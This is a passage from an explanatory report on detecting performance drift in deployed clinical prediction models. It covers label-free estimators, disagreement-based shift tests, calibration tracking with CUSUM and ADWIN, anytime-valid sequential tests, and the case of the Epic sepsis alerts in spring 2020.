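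3. Refit the relation between scores and outcomes on the weighted reference patients, whose outcomes are known. A score of 10% now becomes 12%.
4. Apply the CBPE formulas to the corrected risks of the new patients.

Białek and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of accuracy is off by no more than the average calibration error of the corrected risks on the new data. Measuring that error would take new labels, so a hospital still waiting for them can't calculate the bound. To compare PAPE with other methods, they trained models on US census data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016 and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. Across 959 combinations of dataset and model, PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, AUROC and F1 (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity). Three of PAPE's four developers worked at NannyML, the company whose software includes CBPE.

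The reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. After the ward infection, the inputs look the same as before, so all the weights are about 1 and PAPE produces the same wrong estimate as CBPE. Kivimäki (2025), in slides for *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, lists both concept shift and inputs outside the range of the reference data as cases in which PAPE may fail. For example, a hospital that starts admitting children has no children in its reference data to weight more heavily.

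*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy from the share of new cases whose confidence scores exceed a cut-off. If the model is right on 80% of labelled reference cases, the analyst sets the cut-off at the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. If only 70% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The scores don't have to be correct probabilities, but the method assumes that the share of cases above the cut-off still matches the share the model gets right.

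ATC worked well on many image and text datasets. On new photographs that other researchers had collected for ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. But on test images from subgroups absent from the training data, such as new kinds of animal within a known category, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. Garg and colleagues also construct a simple problem in which ATC overestimates accuracy because the informative input has a narrower range than before.

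Kivimäki and colleagues point out that such tests use thousands of cases per estimate, while practical monitoring often has only hundreds. In their own experiments on synthetic data with covariate shift, simple average confidence beat more complicated estimators in many cases, but the ranking varied greatly from case to case, and estimation error often rose and fell with calibration error.

Later methods make similar assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which estimates the accuracy of image classifiers, is also limited to covariate shift. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks gradual change by linking current cases back to labelled ones. Its error may grow linearly with time, so it collects true labels for the most uncertain cases once the estimated uncertainty passes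 a limit.

### Looking for models that disagree

Another approach is to check whether the old data still determine the right predictions. If two models do equally well on old patients but make different predictions for new ones, at least one must be wrong about the new patients, and we can't tell which from the old data.

The *Detectron*, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, deliberately looks for such contradictions:

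1. Train a second model of the same type on the old labelled data, with an added reward for contradicting the deployed model on the new batch. The reward is so small that contradicting it on the whole batch counts for less than agreeing with it on one old case.
2. Remove the new cases on which the two models disagree, and train another model to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five such models.
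3. Record the share of new cases on which at least one of them disagreed.
4. Do the same with 100 batches of held-out old cases, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share exceeds 95% of theirs.

A variant replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, a measure of how evenly the models' combined predictions are spread over the possible answers. The previous section's detector for pretrained tabular models also works by trying to contradict the original predictions.

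Ginsberg and colleagues prove that disagreement can reveal a covariate shift. Take n old and n new cases that played no part in training. If the inputs have not changed, the chance that the second model disagrees more often on the new cases is at most

½ × (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For n = 10, the limit is 0.41. It is below one half because ties are possible. If the true chance is higher than this, the inputs must have changed. The practical test departs from the theorem by measuring disagreement on the same new cases it trained on, since splitting a batch of 10 patients would leave too few. Its false-alarm rate comes from the comparison with old batches in step 4.

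*Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring* (D3M), from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoids retraining anything after deployment, so the hospital need not keep the training data at hand. It has three stages:

1. *Train.* Build the model with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over possible scores for each patient instead of one fixed score. The average of this distribution provides the model's actual prediction.
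2. *Calibrate.* Take a batch of held-out old cases, draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the distributions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the actual predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. *Deploy.* Calculate the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the old values.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method that can search every model of the chosen type that fits the old data well. When a shift is harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. When a shift is harmful, the detection rate is high if the batch is large enough and the greatest possible disagreement is larger on new data than on old. If either condition fails, the detection rate can be about as low as the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues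 recommend a more accurate original model as protection, because fewer alternatives then fit the old data.

Both teams tested their methods on heart-disease records. They trained models on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then looked for a shift among patients from Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in California. The models did much worse on these later patients. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm.

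| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The Detectron's main advantage is with very small batches, and the domain classifier catches up at about 40 patients. D3M's results vary widely at 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points across runs, but it reaches 93% with 100 patients and 99% with 200. The comparison is also tilted in D3M's favour, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a 10% false-alarm rate, while their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also left out the stronger, entropy version of the Detectron and reported only the D3M runs that kept false alarms below 10% on unshifted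 data.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied D3M to a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all raised alarms. The two groups were extremely different, with death rates of 0.8% among the younger patients and 7.8% among the older ones.

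None of this helps with the ward infection. The new patients' inputs resemble the old ones, so the second model disagrees with the first no more often than usual, and the alarm rate stays at its usual level. Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels. In Nguyen and colleagues' proof, more disagreement implies more errors only if the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

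### Reproducing the change on old data

A shift in recorded inputs can come from the people or from the software that records them, and the two may affect the model very differently. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose the records show a sudden rise in users with no listening activity. If people really have stopped listening, more of them will leave. But the cause may be a *failed join*, in which the software can't match users to their listening records and fills in zeros. These users are as active as before and no more likely to leave.

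Standard estimators assume one explanation or the other. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to old users who resemble current ones, as PAPE does. *Optimal transport* pairs each current record with an old one and keeps the old outcome, on the assumption that only the recorded values have changed. Leest and colleagues simulated each cause and measured the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

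| Cause of the shift | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed for half of users | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate only if its assumption about the cause is correct. When both causes were present, assuming that the F1 score had not changed gave an error of 0.06, which was lower than either method's error.

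*Counterfactual model testing* reproduces both software faults and changes in the user population on old data with known outcomes. Engineers first check the software's logs to find what has failed and how often. They then damage the old records in the same way, for example by disconnecting the same share of users from their listening records and filling the gaps as the live system does. Next they reweight the old users to match the current population, using only inputs the fault has not affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. They can repeat the test with one fault repaired to estimate how much that repair would help.

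In tests on real datasets with inserted faults, reproducing both causes usually gave the smallest error. For subscriber predictions with missing data, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

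The method requires engineers to have identified each fault and kept the logs needed to reproduce it, and the old data must include the kinds of user now present. It also assumes that users who match on the unaffected inputs still have the same mix of other inputs and outcomes as before, which is false if people's reasons for leaving have changed. This may have happened in Leest and colleagues' illustration, which follows a model for twelve weeks with labels arriving after 37 days. In week 8 the model's performance dropped sharply and the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before, but the estimate missed the drop. The inserted faults were not responsible, and the researchers could not find the cause.

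### How common is pure concept shift?

The impossibility argument matters less in practice if pure concept shifts are rare. WhyShift, a 2023 study of natural shifts in tabular data by Liu and colleagues, found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. It mostly compared places, such as US states, which can differ in many ways that the data don't record. A hospital that compares this year with last year may find fewer such differences. The inputs may also have changed along with P(Y|X), so the study doesn't show how often a concept shift is undetectable without fresh outcomes.

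Later evidence is indirect. PAPE's success on census data suggests that its assumption was at least a useful approximation there over two years. Leest and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. On twelve public datasets, they estimated the benefit of repairing a fault by matching old cases to the current population, either on inputs alone or on outcomes too. When the fault was missing data, adding outcomes reduced the average error in the estimated accuracy benefit from 0.47 to 0.27 percentage points, and it helped more when the populations differed more. Matching on inputs alone had therefore missed something relevant, though part of the gap may have arisen because the fault made some inputs unusable for matching.

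Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' model for predicting death within 14 days, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no performance in later half-years. But they define deterioration by counting wrong classifications, and because about 4% of patients die, predicted risks could become badly wrong while few classifications change. The Veterans Affairs models in the first section did lose calibration, but a change in the mix of patients could also have caused that.

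### When the inputs change as well

Defenders of input monitoring can reply that real events that change P(Y|X) usually change the inputs too. After the failed join, for example, users recorded as inactive become less likely to leave, because many of them are really active. This is a concept shift in the recorded data, but it comes with a surge of zeros that a simple test can detect. Similarly, a new disease may change both the risk of death and the kinds of patient who arrive.

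The reply holds only when the cause acts before the model makes its prediction and affects the recorded inputs. This rules out causes that act later, such as the ward infection or a new treatment given after admission, and causes that act through something the hospital doesn't record. The reply also fails if the hospital changes how it defines the outcome.

A trace may also be too faint to detect. For any detector,

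chance of alarm after the change ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new batches of data, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound depends only on how far the inputs have moved, so a change that doubles the death rate may be harder to detect than a harmless one. Suppose the new treatment halves deaths and also attracts a few more elderly patients, so that the share aged 80 or over rises from 20% to 22%. In a month with 400 admissions, that is a rise of one standard deviation. A test for an increase at the 5% level would raise an alarm in only about a quarter of such months.

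The hospital can sometimes detect the cause by monitoring data that the model doesn't use as inputs. A count of positive blood cultures might reveal the ward infection, and prescriptions would reveal a new drug. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to these data, because their distribution has changed. But a rise in prescriptions doesn't show whether the drug works, so the hospital can't tell from it in which direction, or how far, to correct the predicted risks.

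## How are accuracy and calibration tracked once outcomes arrive?

Once the outcomes for a month's patients are known, the hospital can compare them with the model's predictions of death and measure the error directly. Most methods for doing this track calibration, which often worsens while the model's ranking of patients by risk stays about as accurate, as happened with the Veterans Affairs models in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*. These methods don't adjust the recorded outcomes, even though a prediction can lead doctors to give a treatment that changes the outcome.

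### Observed and expected deaths

The simplest measure is the *observed-to-expected ratio*, which divides the number of deaths by the sum of the predicted risks:

O/E = Σ Y / Σ p

A ratio of 1.3 means 30% more deaths than the model predicted. If the predictions are correct, the number of deaths varies around the expected number with a variance of Σ p(1 − p), so an analyst can work out how unusual any given ratio is.

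Davis and colleagues call the ratio a crude measure because it may hide drift within the ranges of risk that matter most to doctors. Suppose the model scores 100 patients at 10% and another 100 at 30%, but 20% of each group die. The hospital expects 40 deaths and counts 40, so the ratio is 1, even though doctors can no longer use the scores to tell which group is at higher risk. The ratio also depends on complete records. Vanderbilt's figures for its readmission model may leave out patients readmitted to other hospitals, so if more patients started going elsewhere, the ratio would fall even if the model and the quality of care stayed the same.

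The calibration intercept and slope give more detail. To estimate them, the analyst fits a line to the recent patients:

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope is b, which is 0 in the example above. For the intercept, analysts usually fix b at 1 and estimate only a. If every patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the true risk rises to 13%, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.35, and the intercept moves from 0 to ln 1.35, or about 0.30.

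The slope can miss a change in the overall death rate. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which the outcome steadily became more or less common. The intercept of a model left unchanged moved further from 0 at each check, but its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, and it ranked patients about as well as the updated models. In *Validation of clinical prediction models*, Stevens and Poppe show that a slope of 1 can accompany either good or bad calibration. They note that the paper that introduced the slope described it as a measure of "spread".

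The analyst tracks these measures by recalculating them on a moving window of recent patients. A shorter window gives noisier estimates but reflects changes sooner. Suppose the hospital makes 200 predictions a week, each of 10%. The ratio has a standard deviation of 0.11 from chance alone in a four-week window, compared with 0.03 in a 52-week window. But four weeks after the true risk rises to 13%, the four-week ratio averages 1.30, while the 52-week ratio averages only 1.02. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which describes models for Covid-19 inpatients, discusses the same trade-off and uses a window of 2,000 patients for updating, which would be ten weeks of admissions for the death model.

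### How long detection takes

The same figures give an estimate of the detection delay. After the rise to 13%, the hospital has 26 deaths a week on average instead of the expected 20. If the model were still correct, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.2, so an excess of 6 in one week is unremarkable. After w weeks, the excess averages 6w, while the standard deviation has grown only to 4.2√w. The excess reaches three standard deviations when

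6w = 3 × 4.24 × √w, so w = 4.5

The labels for the last of these patients arrive 30 days later, which brings the total to almost nine weeks. By then, the hospital has admitted about 1,760 patients whose predicted risks were too low, and about 50 more of them will die than the model predicted.

More generally, if the risk rises from p to p + d, the number of patients needed is about 9p(1 − p)/d². The table applies this formula to a busy hospital and to one with a tenth of the admissions. The waiting times include the 30-day label delay.

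| Rise in true risk | Patients needed | Wait at 200 a week | Wait at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 81 | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 30% to 39% | 233 | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 10% to 13% | 900 | 9 weeks | 49 weeks |
| 1% to 1.3% | 9,900 | 54 weeks | 9.6 years |

When risk doubles at the busy hospital, nearly all of the wait is label delay, so a better statistical test would hardly shorten it. For rare outcomes and small hospitals, most of the wait is spent collecting enough cases. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their data through the exchanges that already share health records. Ten hospitals with 20 admissions a week each would together detect the rise from 10% to 13% in nine weeks if it happened at all ten, but pooling would dilute a rise that happened at only one.

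These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the analyst starts counting on the day the risk changes. If the count began a year earlier, the total would include the variation from 52 normal weeks, and the excess would take about 18 weeks to reach three standard deviations instead of 4.5. About half the time, chance would make the wait even longer. A monitor therefore needs a way to discard data from before the change without knowing when the change began.

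### CUSUM charts

The *CUSUM chart* (cumulative sum) does this by resetting itself. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and it became a standard tool of industrial quality control. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Steiner and others adapted it in 2000 to monitor surgery, where some patients are at much higher risk than others.

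For this *risk-adjusted CUSUM*, the analyst chooses an odds ratio R that would be important to detect, such as 2 for a doubling of the odds of death. If the odds have changed by this factor, a patient with a predicted risk of p has a true risk of Rp/(1 − p + Rp). Each patient's score is the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under the changed risk than under the predicted one:

W = Y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

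Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. The chart adds up the scores but never goes below zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

Here is the chart for six patients, with R = 2:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Score W | Chart S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | survived | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | died | +0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 20% | survived | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 40% | died | +0.36 | 0.83 |
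| 5 | 10% | survived | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 10% | died | +0.60 | 1.33 |

A death raises the chart more when the patient's predicted risk was lower, for example 4% rather than 40%. If the predictions are correct, the average score is negative, so the chart keeps falling back to zero. For patients at 10% predicted risk, the average is −0.026. If their actual odds of death are double the predicted odds, the average becomes +0.031, and the chart climbs until it crosses its limit. A chart with R = 2 stays near zero when deaths fall, so the hospital needs a second chart with R below 1 to detect a new treatment that saves lives.

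A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. By a standard approximation, with 200 patients a week and R = 1.35, a limit of 3.9 gives a false alarm about once a year and detects the rise from 10% to 13% in about three weeks. A limit of 5.4 gives a false alarm about every five years and detects the rise in about five weeks, close to the 4.5 weeks needed by an analyst who knows when the rise began. The label delay adds to all of these times. Because deaths become known before survivals, the hospital should add patients in order of admission, once their 30 days are over. Otherwise the chart would climb throughout its first month even with a perfect model.

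Franck and colleagues extend the chart to also detect predictions that have become too extreme or not extreme enough, which appear as a change in slope. They also replace the fixed limit with one that depends on the current patients. At each step, the software simulates thousands of outcomes, assuming the predictions are correct, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated charts would cross it. With that share at 0.5%, calibrated predictions produced a false alarm every 205 to 234 steps on average. When the odds of the event had doubled, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 steps with one patient per step, and 20 steps with three. At one patient per step, a hospital with 200 patients a week would get a false alarm about every week, so it would need to choose a much smaller share.

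In a test on photographs, they did use a stricter setting, one in 100,000. They trained a model to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any aeroplanes or birds, then introduced both after 8,000 other images. The chart raised an alarm after 47 of the new images. In a second run without new kinds of object, it raised none in 10,000 images. But they had recalibrated the model on those same 10,000 images, which made a false alarm less likely than it would be in practice.

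Machine-learning software often includes CUSUM under the name *Page-Hinkley test*. Franck and colleagues point out that quality engineers measure departures from a fixed target or from the average of a reference period, while the machine-learning version usually uses the average of all data so far, including the newest. If performance declines slowly, that average declines with it, and the chart underestimates the change.

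### Adaptive windows and dynamic calibration curves

CUSUM works best when the analyst knows what size of change to look for. *ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, doesn't require the analyst to specify a size. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and compares the average of the older values with the average of the newer ones at many split points. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, it drops the older values and reports a change. While nothing changes, the window grows and its average becomes more precise.

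In the simplest version, the limit for a split into n₀ older and n₁ newer cases is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ is the permitted false-alarm rate at each step. For 1,000 older and 1,000 newer cases with δ = 5%, the limit is 0.11, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% would go undetected. A refinement that uses the variance of the data lowers the limit to 0.09, which is just enough. This caution is expensive for small changes. With a year of past patients in the window, even the refined version would need about half a year of new patients to detect a rise in the death rate from 10% to 13%.

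Sharon Davis and others at Vanderbilt combined ADWIN with a continuously updated picture of calibration. Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, calls this a *dynamic calibration curve*. For each predicted risk, the curve gives the current estimate of how often such patients really die. The detector works in four steps:

1. When a patient's outcome arrives, read off the curve's estimate q for that patient's predicted risk p.
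2. Adjust the curve slightly towards the outcome, by an amount proportional to Y − q. At q = 10%, a death pushes the curve up nine times as far as a survival pushes it down. If 10% is correct, there are nine survivals for every death, and the adjustments cancel out.
3. Record the gap between the predicted risk and the curve.
4. Apply ADWIN to the sequence of gaps, and raise an alarm if recent gaps are larger than earlier ones. The newer part of the window then gives the developers a set of patients on whom to update the model.

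Because the curve covers the whole range of risk, the detector can find the failure in which the 10% and 30% groups both die at a rate of 20%. The detector doesn't depend on how the model calculates its predictions, although Franck and colleagues describe the approach as limited to logistic regression. Large adjustments make the curve follow noise, while small ones make it lag behind real changes. Successive gaps come from almost the same curve, so they aren't independent, and ADWIN's guarantee on false alarms doesn't strictly apply.

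Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) called the detector highly accurate in a variety of tests on simulated data and also reported accurate detection in case studies. In the simulations, the windows suggested for updating consisted mainly of patients from after the drift had started. The simulations are stronger evidence than the case studies because experimenters know exactly when the drift began, rather than having to infer it from real records.

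Davis designed the detector to replace scheduled updates, which can do harm when nothing has changed. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that the updated models ended up slightly worse calibrated than the one that was not updated. An unnecessary update triggered by a false alarm can have the same effect.

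### The cost of looking often

Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely, as the first section noted. If the hospital tests fresh, independent data every day at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The analyst may prefer to test all the data collected so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated up to 1,000 tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and repeatedly calculated an ordinary 90% lower confidence bound for that chance. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. With a fixed limit, such as three standard deviations, a false alarm is certain if monitoring continues long enough.

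One remedy is to divide a total false-alarm rate of 5% among all future tests. If each test gets half the rate of the one before, the 30th raises an alarm only at about 6.5 standard deviations. If the rate instead falls with the square of the test's number, the 30th test's threshold is about 4 standard deviations. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that both corrections are stricter than necessary because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

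### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

*Anytime-valid* methods avoid the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a classifier is supposed to have an error rate of at most 10%. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit, which is multiplied by 1.9 after each wrong prediction and by 0.9 after each correct one. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm at 20 units, and the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 5%.

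If the true error rate is 20% from the start, the gambler typically reaches 20 units after about 70 patients. But if the model first works normally for 200 patients, the gambler's money typically shrinks to about 0.002 units, and the gambler has to win back the loss before an alarm is possible. Practical methods therefore vary the size of the bets or keep some money in reserve.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bets to build a lower bound on the model's current error rate. At any moment, the bound is the lowest rate that a gambler has not yet disproved by winning enough money. The monitor raises an alarm when

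lower bound on current error > upper bound on reference error + ε

where ε is the tolerance for harm from the first section. The upper bound is needed because the reference error is itself only an estimate. In one of their experiments, 1,000 reference cases added about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound then had to exceed the measured reference error by 7.5 points. The test accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, and a version with a different bound allows the data to keep drifting.

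In tests with altered images of handwritten digits, the monitor checked for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Several easily visible alterations did not seriously reduce accuracy. Moving the digit within the image was the only change that consistently did, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye.

Starting a new test at every time point, which the first section gave as a remedy for slow-moving averages, weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm rate of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, or only 20 cases when δ is 5%. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, a hospital with 200 patients a week would have to set δ to about 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another way to detect changes that start at an unknown time, with a shorter expected delay when the harm is greater.

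*Conformal test martingales* apply the betting idea to any change in the data. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe how they work:

1. Give each case a score for how strange it is, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome. A patient who dies after a prediction of 4% scores 0.96.
2. Calculate the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one, and break ties at random. This share is the *conformal p-value*. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
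3. Bet that it will be small, for example by multiplying the money by 1.5 − p. A very strange case with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.95 by 0.55. If all values are equally likely, the average factor is 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the money ever reaches c times its starting value. If nothing has changed, the chance of this is at most 1/c.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that this procedure detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The weighted version from Prinster and colleagues partly addresses this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones, so that a moderate covariate shift no longer makes new cases look unusual. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when the reweighting should start. On data from a US survey of medical spending, the weighted martingale raised no alarm about a shift that had not made the predictions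 less reliable, whereas the ordinary one did.

Comparing the two martingales also helps identify the cause. An alarm from the main martingale without a change in the inputs points to a concept shift, while alarms from both point to a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting to correct. This rule can mislead when an event changes both the mix of patients and their risks, because the two alarms would then suggest a covariate shift alone.

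Prinster and colleagues simulated concept shifts in three datasets and compared how quickly their method and the tests from Podkopaev and Ramdas detected them. The table gives the average delay, measured in cases.

| Guarantee and method | Medical spending | Bike rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | | | |
| Weighted martingale | 116 | 190 | 173 |
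| Test of the loss | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| At least 20,000 cases to a false alarm on average | | | |
| Weighted martingale | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Test of the loss | 111 | 154 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast with the strict guarantee, but with the weaker one the difference was small on two of the three datasets. The tests also differ in purpose, since only the test of the loss is designed specifically to detect worse performance. A theorem behind the weighted version, about a broad class of shifts, lacked an assumption and needed a correction after publication. That assumption holds automatically for the covariate shifts in these experiments, so the results still stand.

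### Combining a few labels with many model-made ones

All these tests become slow when labels are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds labels made by a second model, which may be cheap but wrong. It uses the real labels to measure and remove the second model's bias:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by the second model + (true error − judged error) on labelled cases

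Suppose a hospital has 1,500 X-rays without a diagnosis and 100 that a radiologist has read. The second model estimates that the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the 1,500 and 13% of the 100. The radiologist finds that the deployed model is wrong on 18% of the 100. The second model's estimate for the 100 was therefore 5 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%.

This estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the second model is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the current ones. It can also be more precise than an estimate from the labels alone. The radiologist's 100 readings give an error rate of 18% with a standard error of 3.8 points. If the second model judges 95 of those 100 readings correctly, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points.

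The monitor uses these estimates in the alarm rule from Podkopaev and Ramdas and keeps the rule's guarantee on false alarms, whatever the quality of the second model. A multiplier on the second model's contribution limits the damage if its judgments are uninformative. The software sets this multiplier from past data and makes it larger when the errors estimated by the second model have closely followed the true errors.

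In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The first row of the table describes an image classifier that received increasingly noisy pictures. The second describes a small language model that began to receive questions too hard for it.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
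| Harder questions | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The additional labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. A monitor that used no real labels raised no alarm about the images. More accurate second models gave earlier alarms on the questions, on average at step 450 for the best and step 509 for the weakest. Most experiments allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%, which is high, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays.

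The second model can also slow detection. The corrected estimate for a single step can be below 0 or above 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. The method speeds up detection only if the second model reduces the variance enough to compensate.

The method works best when labels are expensive but available quickly, as with X-rays that a radiologist could read the same day. It helps less with the death model, whose labels cost almost nothing but take a month to arrive. The correction needs real labels from the same period as the unlabelled cases, and patients admitted this week have none yet. If the hospital used last month's labels, it would have to assume that the second model's bias had not changed since, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

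## Would monitors have caught failures that came suddenly?

When a model fails within days, outcome labels usually arrive too late to trigger the first alarm, so it has to come from monitoring the inputs, the predictions or the data supply. Such monitors should be well suited to sudden failures, because the weeks before and after the change look so different. Researchers have documented three cases in enough detail to check this: a sepsis alert during the first wave of Covid-19, a program that reads mammograms, and a model that predicts deaths among cancer patients. In each case, a useful warning had to come before people noticed the problem, stand out from ordinary variation, and reach someone who could act on it.

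### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, scores every hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses complained that there were too many.

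Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case. Between the third week before that case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

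Their weekly figures are enough to reconstruct a simple control chart. The limits in the table lie three standard deviations from the average of the eight weeks before the first case.

| Days since the week of the first case began | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| *Limit* | *below 9,854* | *above 1,047* | *above 10.3%* |
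| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

The share of patients with an alert crosses its limit on the data for days 7 to 13, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. The total number of alerts stays just under its limit until day 20 because the number of patients was falling, and crosses it only on the data for days 21 to 27, about when Michigan acted. The number of patients crosses its limit first, but the hospitals already knew it was falling because they had cancelled the operations themselves.

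These combined figures make the chart look better than it would have been at one hospital. The average hospital had about 360 patients on days 7 to 13, and the rise in its share of alerts would have been about one standard deviation on any one day. A week later the daily rise would have been about 3.6 standard deviations. A single hospital could therefore have expected a clear alarm between days 14 and 20, at most two weeks before the pause. The eight-week reference window is also short, which makes the chart's limits uncertain, but not enough to cast doubt on a jump to 15%.

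It is harder to tell whether the chart would have raised an alarm before the nurses complained, because their complaints came before the pause and only the date of the pause is known. A chart would at least have given the hospital's AI committee a number to consider alongside the complaints. The committee had the authority to switch the alerts off, so it could have acted on an earlier alarm.

### Did the sepsis model become less accurate?

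A rise in alerts doesn't show that the alerts were wrong. The patients who stayed away were those awaiting planned surgery, who are healthier than most. In the extreme case, none of them would have triggered an alert, and the 953 daily alerts from three weeks before the first case would amount to 14.4% of the 6,634 patients present three weeks after it. The drop in patient numbers alone could therefore explain almost half of the rise to 21%.

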